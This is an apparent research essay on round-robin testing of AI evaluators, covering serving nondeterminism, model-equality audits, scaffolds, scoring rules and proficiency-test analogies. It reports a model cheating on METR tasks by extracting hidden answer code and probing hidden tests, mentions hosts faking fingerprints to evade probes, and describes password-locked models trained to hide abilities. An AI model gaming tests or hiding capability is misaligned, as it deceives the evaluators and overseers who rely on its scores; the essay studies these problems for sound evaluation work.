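Even an unchanged server can give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the server normally draws one at random. At temperature zero the server always takes the most probable token, so the output should be identical each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that outputs from commercial APIs still vary at this setting. In a test described by tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026), a thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different completions.

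This happens because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of such operations for every token. Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is that the answer to one person's request depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

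These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text, and the answers can diverge widely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a 2024 maths competition varied by up to 9%. According to the summary of these results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models' answers diverged on practically every problem within about the first hundred tokens. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers to anyone who needs repeatable output.

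Software can also remove the effect of batch size by fixing the order of the additions. According to a forum thread on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, every run of the test produced the same completion with Thinking Machines Lab's version, though one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the SGLang engine. Fixing the order on one type of chip does not make the results match those from another type, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation* tries to solve.

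A round robin can tolerate outputs that vary from run to run. Variation from server load is part of the noise, and repetition averages it out. But if one participant always uses a different chip or number format from the rest, the effect is in every run and becomes part of M<sub>i</sub>. The coordinator therefore has to make sure that all participants draw from the same distribution of answers. Identical answers make checking easier but aren't required.

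### Four ways to share a model

| Arrangement | What can still differ | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant runs the open weights | Precision, hardware, inference engine, prompt formatting, default settings | Every participant |
| One host serves the open weights to all | Rate limits, server load, software updates during the round | The host, though anyone with the weights can check it |
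| The developer serves a snapshot | Filters and rate limits on each account, hidden system prompts, faulty servers, unannounced changes | The developer |
| A neutral site runs a sealed copy | Little within the site, but the copy may behave differently from the public product | The site's operator, and the developer that supplied the copy |

**Each participant runs the weights.** This requires the least from the coordinator, but it allows all the differences that Pape and colleagues measured. The coordinator can reduce them by specifying the chip and sending a container, a package that holds the engine, its exact version and all its settings. Some models are also too large for participants to run themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that most users of Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot, have to rely on someone else's server.

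If an evaluator normally runs models itself, it is fair to count a deviation caused by serving the model badly against it, because a government relying on its work would receive the same wrong figure. But an evaluator that tests closed models usually works through the developer's API, so a mistake with Ollama's default settings would show very little about how well it tests closed models.

**One host should serve all participants** so that hidden defaults affect them alike. If the host applies a repetition penalty, everyone's scores may fall, but they remain comparable across evaluators. The host should be a server reserved for the exercise, because on a public service other customers' traffic affects the answers and the provider may update its software at any time. Participants also need the same rate limits. They need to call the server directly, since Epoch AI's results for Fireworks show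 that an intermediary can affect scores. The form of the interface can also affect them. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on an agent test between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate.

**The developer serves a snapshot.** For most closed models this is the only practical choice. A snapshot's name identifies the weights, but the developer may still change the software around them, by accident or on purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An agent may send 50 requests during one task. If faults struck 16% of requests at random, the chance that none of the 50 would be affected is about 1 in 6,000. Participants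 who tested in a week with many faults would get lower scores than those who tested a month later, and the gap would look like a difference between evaluators.

Participants' accounts can also have different permissions. Developers sometimes relax their filters for trusted testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. Results from a test of hacking skill could not be compared if half the tasks were refused on one participant's account. The developer should give all participants the same permissions, and its own team should access the model the same way as everyone else, not through an internal copy without filters.

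**A neutral site runs a sealed copy.** *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this for ranking models. Every model would run in one sealed environment, and the operators would log all inputs and outputs and sign the logs so that nobody could alter them later. The same arrangement would suit a round robin in which several evaluators bring their tests to a single model. It gives the best control over serving and a record for settling disputes. However, the developer has to send its weights off-site, and the sealed site may not have the tools an evaluator normally uses. The developer could also supply a slightly different model from the one it sells, and the site's operator could detect this only by comparing the copy with the public version.

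Weight security is another reason not to have a dozen organisations run a powerful model themselves. For an open model, the second arrangement seems best because the coordinator can keep its own copy of the weights and check the host's model against it.

### A procedure for checking

The checks below compare files to see whether the weights are the same, and test the model's behaviour, which is the only way to notice a changed setting or a faulty server.

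1. The coordinator writes a specification of the test item, with the model version, precision, engine, chips, prompt formatting, system prompt, filters and default settings. Pape and colleagues recommend a similar list for self-hosted models. For a managed API, they suggest recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings and any code that the provider attaches to its answers to identify the system behind them.
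2. Whoever holds the weights calculates a hash of each file, which is a short string that changes if even one bit of the file does. The coordinator compares the hashes with a published list. It should do the same for the container and the prompt template, because the weights can be correct while the template is wrong.
3. Before testing starts, the coordinator sends a fixed set of probe prompts through every participant's own connection to the model, many times each, and stores the answers.
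4. It tests statistically whether the answers from each connection could have come from the reference copy or, for a closed model, from the same source as the others'.
5. While the round lasts, it repeats a small and cheap set of probes every day, and it watches for errors and cut-off answers.
6. After the last participant has finished, it runs the full set again and compares the answers with those from step 3.

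The coordinator also has to decide in advance what to do if a check fails, because once one has failed, the coordinator may already know whose results would suffer. If the model changed on a known date, the coordinator could discard the results from after that date or ask the participants to repeat those tests.

#### Testing whether two connections lead to the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for step 4. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, P and Q, at temperature one. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then averages the counts for pairs within P (S<sub>PP</sub>), for pairs within Q (S<sub>QQ</sub>) and for pairs with one answer from each (S<sub>PQ</sub>), and calculates:

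D = S<sub>PP</sub> + S<sub>QQ</sub> − 2S<sub>PQ</sub>

If one model wrote all the answers, pairs of answers across the two sets match about as often as pairs within a set, and D is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions within each set but 10 across the sets, D is 4. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates D each time to see how often chance produces a value at least as large as the real one.

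With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. The false-alarm rate was 5%. Swapping in an entirely different model was easier to detect, and the test detected every such swap except those between relatives in the Llama family, which it detected about three times out of four. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which users send requests) for Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the endpoints gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had published.

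The test needs only text, so a coordinator can use it on a closed model, either to compare two participants' connections or to compare this week's answers with last week's. But it is poor at detecting a fault that affects only some requests. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) randomly replaced 20% of one model's answers with another's in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the test flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance. A routing fault like Anthropic's could produce such a mixture. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that ranks each answer from the API among answers from a local copy. This test did better than Gao and colleagues' approach at detecting complete swaps among five small open models.

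Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for mixtures, where a different model answers some of the requests. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and calculates how surprising each answer from the API would be if that copy had written it. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the answers as a whole look typical, and counts the individual answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a different model, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of the two older tests had no power in the settings where the researchers tried them. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate stayed below 7%. The test failed almost completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform and writing long answers. This matters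 for a round robin because a developer might serve a neighbouring version by mistake.

*API-TAIL* also allows differences that a round robin shouldn't. It is designed to catch providers who cheat, so it treats repetition penalties of up to 1.1 as legitimate, even though a penalty of 1.1 lowered the score of Pape and colleagues' model by 11.7 points in Ollama. Four-bit versions of the models also passed when the answers were short. A round robin needs a stricter comparison that accepts only the exact configuration in the specification.

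Running many comparisons makes false alarms more likely. Eight participants form 28 pairs, so a coordinator who tested every pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would expect one or two false alarms even if everyone had the same model. Comparing each participant only with a reference copy takes eight tests, and lowering the false-alarm rate of each to about 0.6% keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. The lower rate makes each test less sensitive, so the coordinator would have to collect more answers to compensate.

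A difference in wording may not affect the scores, so the coordinator needs to know how many points it adds or subtracts. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between D and the difference in accuracy on a coding test. It is safer to measure M<sub>i</sub> directly by running one short benchmark through every connection with the same script. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly, detecting a 2-point gap between two connections with reasonable confidence takes about 3,200 answers from each, for example 200 questions asked 16 times each. This is practical for short questions but probably not for agent tasks that run for hours.

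#### Watching for changes during the round

For the daily probes, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model changes how often each one appears. The coordinator can find these prompts without knowing anything about the model, by sending many very short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples the chosen prompts 50 times as a baseline. After that, three samples of each of five prompts are enough for a check.

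The method could usually detect even a single step of further training. In trials on deliberately altered open models, it scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 for the same money. Hourly checks with the method would cost about $2 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. The endpoints were mostly cheap ones for open models, so the rate is weak evidence about a developer's dated snapshots. But a round robin could easily last longer than 23 days, and a coordinator using an ordinary public endpoint would run a real risk of it changing during the exercise.

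The method also doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found usable prompts for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the model produced was invisible. Closed reasoning models could pose the same problem. No prompt would alternate between answers on a fully deterministic server, but the coordinator could instead check whether today's output is identical to yesterday's.

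A deceptive host could recognise the probes and answer them with the correct model. *API-TAIL* cites a study showing that providers can fake a model's fingerprint. The coordinator should therefore keep the probes secret and mix them with ordinary requests. If the host cooperates, stronger checks are possible, such as fixing the random seed and comparing each token with a trusted copy's output. Full cryptographic proof is much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

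### Retirement, and the choice between old and current models

Stability also fails when a provider withdraws the model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected matches this redirect. A participant who tested in February under the old name would have got normal answers from the wrong model. Together AI announced the change in its public log, so the coordinator has to read such logs as well as run probes.

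Before choosing a snapshot, the coordinator should ask the developer for a retirement date in writing. If participants test for eight weeks and the analysis takes another eight, the model has to stay available for at least four months, and longer if participants may query their results and repeat a run. The developer should also agree to keep the weights after retirement and to reopen access if a dispute requires it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but its behaviour also depends on the inference software and chips used to run it, and the software may not be maintained. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed, 44 had gone six months without an update to their main code. The coordinator should therefore archive the container along with the weights and record which chips the model ran on.

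An old open model is easier to share. The coordinator can hash it, run a reference copy, use every test described above and repeat the exercise years later. But nobody makes release decisions about old models, and an evaluator's offset on one model may not carry over to another. For instance, a token limit that hardly affects a weak agent may hold back a strong one, as the UK institute's cyber tests suggest.

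The newest models are also a poor choice. Epoch AI notes that bugs are common when a model is released and disappear over time, and it found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was then new, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Before release, the developer may still be changing the model. A frontier model that is a few months old and has a distant retirement date avoids most of these problems, and it is still close to the models that governments and developers have to make decisions about.

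If participants can afford it, they could measure two models in the same round, an open model on a shared host and a current frontier model through its developer's API. If an evaluator's scores are 8 points low on both, the problem is probably in its own method, because the two models have different weights, hosts and software. If its scores are low only on the frontier model, the coordinator should check the filters and rate limits on the evaluator's API account before drawing any conclusion about the evaluator. The comparison would also show whether deviations on the open model predict those on the frontier model. If they do, later rounds could use open models alone.

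## One common protocol or free choice of method

Once every participant has access to the same model, the organiser has to decide how much of the measurement to prescribe. The organiser can write a protocol that sets the tasks, prompts, tools, token limits, number of runs and scoring, and ask everyone to follow it. Or it can specify only the quantity to be measured, such as the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks at a given budget, and let participants measure it as they would for a client or a government.

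A fixed protocol shows whether evaluators can carry out the same instructions. If one evaluator's results differ from the others', it has probably misread an instruction, made a coding error or set up the model wrongly. Free choice of method shows how far the evaluators' real assessments agree, because each result also reflects the evaluator's preferred scaffold, prompts and scoring rules. Evaluators who agree under a fixed protocol may still disagree in their ordinary work, because the protocol may settle questions on which they differ, such as how to prompt the model on SQuAD 2.0 in the Network's pilot.

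Even when participants can choose their own method, they should have to use their everyday one. *Challenges in Drug Surveillance* describes a proficiency test for four services that check the contents of recreational drugs. The coordinator set no protocol because the services have different resources, but each service had to treat the 20 samples as it would in its daily work. If an AI evaluator put its best engineers on a round robin for a month, the result would be poor evidence about the four-day assessments it does before a release.

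### How much the method changes the result

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Prompts matter much less on simple question-and-answer tests. Four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, the science test, use different instructions and default temperatures between 0 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance alone.

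The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, with OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a related benchmark. The Center used Codex to see whether it could reproduce OpenAI's reported scores.

| Model | Center, with Terminus-2 (%) | Center, with Codex (%) | Reported by OpenAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
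| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

For the nano model, the Center's score with Terminus-2 was 15 points below OpenAI's. With Codex it was 0.3 points below, so the scaffold explains almost the whole gap. For the full-size GPT-5.4, switching to Codex narrowed the gap from 7.2 points to 3. The remaining gap must have another cause, perhaps chance or the fixes that the Center applied before its runs.

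A common scaffold can also favour some models over others. With the Terminus-2 scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points above GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was 4 points ahead in the two developers' own figures. An organiser that picks one scaffold for a two-model round robin may therefore understate what one of the models can do.

#### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but those runs used different levels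 of reasoning effort. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. A coordinator therefore cannot correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between the two was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort.

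ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Both scores are useful as long as nobody mixes them. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

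#### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can matter even more than scaffolds. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR counts such exploits as cheating, along with any strategy the task forbids.

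| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same runs, so the scoring rule alone explains why the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

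The effect of the scoring rule can also depend on the scaffold. METR believes a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator whose instructions clearly forbid shortcuts might record fewer of them, and the choice of scoring rule would then matter less.

### What a fixed protocol has to specify

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between generating a model's outputs and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for everyone. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model can do.

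The guide takes its design principles from a draft on automated benchmark evaluations by the US standards agency NIST: comparability, external validity (test conditions should resemble real use) and cost control. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Network's preliminary agreement came out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and reflects much of NIST's own work.

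The Network excluded tests of agents from its guide, although it considers many of the guide's practices suitable for them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. The table below combines the Network's advice with what the joint tests and the examples above suggest for agents.

| Element | What the protocol should state | What participants might otherwise do differently |
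|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version and a list of every task | Use an older version or leave out some tasks |
| Prompts | Full text, including worked examples and any system message | Add hints or ask for step-by-step reasoning |
| Tools | Scaffold version, tools, internet access and how the model keeps its memory | Discard the model's reasoning between steps |
| Token budget | Limit per attempt, reasoning effort and what happens at the limit | Stop the model before it answers |
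| Attempts | Number per task and how to combine them | Report the best attempt or the average |
| Exclusions | Which errors justify a rerun and which tasks may drop out | Remove different tasks from the total |
| Scoring | Code or rubric, any judge model and the rule on cheating | Accept answers that others reject |

The protocol should also fix the temperature and the related settings for how the model picks each word.

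Evaluators can run a model in exactly the same way and still publish very different scores if they score repeated attempts differently, so the scoring rule needs more care than it may seem to. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, and three evaluators each make five attempts. The first reports the share of attempts that succeed, which will be 30% on average. The second counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and has an 83% chance of counting it (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). The third requires at least three successes and has a 16% chance.

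Excluding tasks causes smaller gaps that are easy to overlook. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble, while Epoch AI's own runs use 484. If a model solves 350 of 477 problems, it scores 73.4%, but counting the other 23 as failures lowers its score to 70.0%. A protocol should require participants to report how many tasks they attempted, how many they dropped and why they dropped each one.

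The organiser must also decide whether to distribute the protocol as a document or as a finished program. The Network recommends established software such as Inspect, because evaluators who write everything themselves make more mistakes. But if all participants run the same program, the exercise tests little beyond their connection to the model. A shared program would have prevented Singapore's error in the pilot, for example. To test the evaluators, it seems best to supply the tasks and their software environments ready-made and let participants write the code that runs the model and marks the answers.

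### What pre-registration adds

Pre-registration means evaluators commit to a plan before they collect data. Under the Network's definition, they also draft the report and have the planned experiments reviewed and approved before they start working with the model.

A registered plan stops evaluators from choosing a method by its result. An evaluator with three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol could otherwise publish whichever one it found most plausible. In a proficiency test, it could publish the one closest to what it expected the other participants to report, since agreeing with them looks like success. When participants choose their own methods, a registered plan also helps the coordinator see how those methods differ before anyone knows whose result is unusual.

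An evaluator that still has to find its final prompt by trial and error cannot register that prompt, but it can register how it will search, such as which tasks it will practise on, how much it will spend and when it will stop. The Network recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for first experiments, about 70–80% of all tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result. It considers tuning a method on the tasks used for the reported score to be one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

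With 200 tasks, this rule leaves only 40 to 60 for the final measurement. That is less of a problem in a round robin than in a single evaluation, because all participants get the same tasks and an unusually hard selection lowers everyone's score. Extra attempts per task can also reduce run-to-run noise.

Plans sometimes fail, for example when a model cheats in a way nobody foresaw. The evaluator should then report the results from both the planned method and the revised one, and give the reason for the change.

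### Running both on the same model

A round robin can combine the two designs. Every participant runs the fixed protocol and then its own method, on the same model and the same tasks. The two results for evaluator i are:

F<sub>i</sub> = μ + X<sub>i</sub> + noise

O<sub>i</sub> = μ + D<sub>i</sub> + X′<sub>i</sub> + noise

F<sub>i</sub> is the score under the fixed protocol and O<sub>i</sub> the score with the evaluator's own method. Here μ is the score that a faultless run of the protocol would give, and D<sub>i</sub> is the number of points that the evaluator's own method adds or removes when carried out properly. X<sub>i</sub> and X′<sub>i</sub> are the evaluator's execution errors in the two parts. Subtracting gives:

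O<sub>i</sub> − F<sub>i</sub> = D<sub>i</sub> + (X′<sub>i</sub> − X<sub>i</sub>) + noise

If an evaluator makes the same error in both parts, the bracket is zero and the difference shows the effect of its method.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The coordinator has run the protocol carefully and found that the correct score is 50%.

| Evaluator | Fixed protocol (%) | Own method (%) | Own minus fixed | Own method, rescored by the coordinator (%) |
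|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | +12 | 62 |
| B | 51 | 60 | +9 | 60 |
| C | 49 | 47 | −2 | 48 |
| D | 41 | 53 | +12 | 62 |
| E | 59 | 61 | +2 | 52 |

A and B carry out the protocol correctly, and their own methods give similar scores to each other, about 10 points higher than the protocol does. C also carries out the protocol correctly and would have looked excellent if the exercise had used only the protocol, but its own method gives a score 15 points lower than A's.

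D scores 9 points too low on the common protocol. Switching to its own method raises D's score by as much as A's method raises A's, so D's method is probably good, and D should look for a fault that lowers its scores on both the protocol and its own method.

With its own method, E got 61%, which is close to A's and B's results, so without the fixed protocol nobody would have suspected a problem. But E's result on the protocol was 9 points too high, and its own method added only 2 points, which suggests that generous scoring is hiding a weak method.

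The standard deviation across the five evaluators is 6.4 points in both parts, but this match alone does not show that the choice of method makes no difference.

For the last column, participants send in their full logs and the coordinator scores them all with the same code. D's score rises to 62%, so the fault was in its scoring. E's falls to 52%, which confirms that its scoring was too generous. C's hardly changes, so its weakness is in how it runs the model. Rescoring usually requires no further runs, and it makes the scoring comparable, as the Network recommends. The coordinator should also keep the participants' own scores, because a proficiency test has to check scoring too.

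The subtraction has two weaknesses. First, it adds noise, because both scores vary. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4, and the 3 points between A's gain and B's could be chance. Second, an evaluator may make an error in only one part. D might have misread the protocol but know its own software well, and then its own result would need no correction. The logs can help show whether an error affected one part or both.

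Participants who have already seen the tasks could adjust their own methods to them, so the order of the steps is important:

1. The coordinator hands out practice tasks of the same kind, and participants tune their own methods on these.
2. Each participant deposits its method with the coordinator, as frozen code and a written plan.
3. The coordinator releases the test tasks. Participants run the fixed protocol and then the method they deposited.
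4. Participants submit their scores and logs before they see anyone else's, and the coordinator rescores the logs.

### An established scheme with free choice of method

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, relies on outside laboratories to analyse samples from inspections and from investigations of alleged attacks, as its *Designated Laboratories* explains. To keep its designation, a laboratory normally has to take part in a proficiency test every calendar year.

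One laboratory prepares the samples, another helps OPCW evaluate the results, and the rest take the test. Participants usually receive three samples, such as soil, water and an extract from a wipe, according to *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014). They also get a blank for each, which is the same material without the added chemicals. The samples contain four to nine added chemicals in all, and participants do not know which. The laboratory that prepares the samples often adds a substance such as diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to identify, according to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*.

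Laboratories in the OPCW's test choose how to clean and analyse the samples, but they should identify each chemical by at least two techniques that give consistent results, and they have to submit their spectra and details of how they prepared the sample. They have 15 days. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes working weekends and long hours, so the test probably measures a laboratory's best work more than its routine work.

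OPCW then grades each laboratory:

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with sufficient data |
| B | Identified all but one |
| C | Identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there (a false positive) |
| F* | Submitted its report late |

In the test that ended in March 2026, 25 regular participants received 12 A's, 8 B's, 3 C's and 2 D's (OPCW, 2026). One laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but received a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them.

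A laboratory that reports a false positive gets an F, however many chemicals it identified correctly. OPCW (2022) records three participants that failed an earlier test this way. After any error, a laboratory must explain the cause and its remedy in writing before taking the next test.

OPCW uses the grades to decide which laboratories can receive real samples. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets the standard at three A's, or two A's and a B, in a laboratory's last three tests. If a designated laboratory performs unsuccessfully, OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and then stops sending it real samples. In March 2026, 4 of the 29 designated laboratories were under suspension.

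The rule on evidence would suit AI evaluation well. A coordinator could accept any scaffold but count a success only if the participant supplies the transcript and if two independent checks, for example by a program and a human reader, agree that the model solved the task without cheating.

The OPCW's automatic F for a false positive is harder to justify for AI. It makes sense for the OPCW because reporting a chemical that was never there could lead to a false accusation against a government. With a frontier model, missing a dangerous capability may do more harm than reporting one that does not exist. Giving an automatic F only for overstatement would also encourage evaluators to report low figures, so an AI scheme should penalise large errors in both directions.

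### Objections to each design

Critics of free choice can point out that nobody can tell why the results differ. Suppose evaluators choose between two scaffolds, two token budgets, two prompts and two rules on cheating. That makes 16 combinations, and five participants can cover at most five of them. If the evaluator that reports the lowest score also has the smallest budget and the strictest rule, nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these lowered the score.

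This objection is correct, but the result is still useful. A government that relies on an evaluator needs to know that the evaluator's figures tend to be 10 points low, even before anyone finds the cause. Good records also make much of the diagnosis possible. The OPCW lets laboratories choose their methods, yet it can tell each one which chemical it missed and whether the problem was detection or insufficient data. In an AI round robin, organisers could make the same kind of diagnosis from logs and rescoring, and could identify execution errors from the fixed part of the exercise.

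With free choice, participants may also measure different quantities, as on SQuAD 2.0. If one evaluator ran Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness and another ran it in the Provider Adapter, their results could differ and both be correct, so the organiser has to say in advance which kind of performance it wants measured.

Under a fixed protocol, by contrast, evaluators can all share one error and agree on a wrong figure. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain the software reviewed solutions by AI models and would have rejected many that pass. Evaluators who all followed the benchmark's scoring could therefore agree perfectly and still overstate how much usable code a model writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier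 coding capabilities* (2026) also calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on some of its contents.

OPCW's results suggest that free choice of method gives only limited protection against shared errors, even though different methods have different weaknesses. In the test described in OPCW (2025), 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted a report missed the same chemical, although they were free to use any method. If OPCW had taken the majority's answer as correct, it would have concluded that the chemical was absent. It noticed the error only because it knew what was in the samples. AI evaluators may be even more alike than these laboratories if they use the same software.

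A fixed protocol may also limit a strong model's performance, as OpenAI argued about the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best models can do. This limitation matters less for judging how well evaluators follow instructions, because it applies to all of them. But nobody should present a score from the fixed-protocol part as the most the model can do.

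If participants cannot run both parts in full, the free part should take priority when the exercise is meant to judge the evaluators, because governments and developers act on results from the evaluators' own methods. A small fixed part can still catch large execution errors. Forty tasks with ten attempts each give 400 attempts, which keeps the standard error from run-to-run noise to at most 2.5 points. That is small enough to detect a 9-point error like D's, but not an error of 2 or 3 points.

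## The reference value: what each result is compared with

In the lead example, the coordinator knew that the water contained 10 micrograms of lead per litre because it had added the lead itself. A participant's deviation is its result minus this reference value, so any error in the reference value affects every participant's deviation. If the water had really contained 11 micrograms per litre, the coordinator would have told every accurate laboratory that its result was 1 microgram too high.

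The current edition of ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, lists five ways to set a reference value (ISO, 2022). Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* (2026) explains that the coordinator has to choose one that suits the aims of the exercise, and that each has its own way of estimating the value's uncertainty. The last column of the table adds an AI version of each.

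| Route | Laboratory version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Add a known amount of lead to clean water | Train a model to hide a known ability or pursue a known objective |
| Certified material | Buy a material with a certified lead content | Use an open model whose score on a test experts have already established |
| One reference laboratory | A trusted laboratory measures the water | A trusted team tests the model with far more runs than the participants |
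| Expert consensus | Several expert laboratories agree on a value | Several experienced teams agree on a score |
| Participant consensus | Take the median or average of all results | The same |

A certified material is quick to use, and its certificate states the uncertainty. But Thompson and colleagues warn that participants may recognise the material and work out the certified value. Similarly, an AI evaluator could look up a well-known open model's benchmark score. New frontier models, which most need testing, have no established score.

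### Models with a known answer

NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, offers a test in which it prepares a mixture by weighing the components and sends it to a laboratory without the certificate. It then compares the laboratory's result with the weighed composition. The OPCW's prepared samples work similarly. The uncertainty of the reference value is usually small because it comes mainly from the weighing and the purity of the components.

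Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced something similar for a model's abilities. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password sees the weak performance, while the coordinator can use the password to measure how well the model can do.

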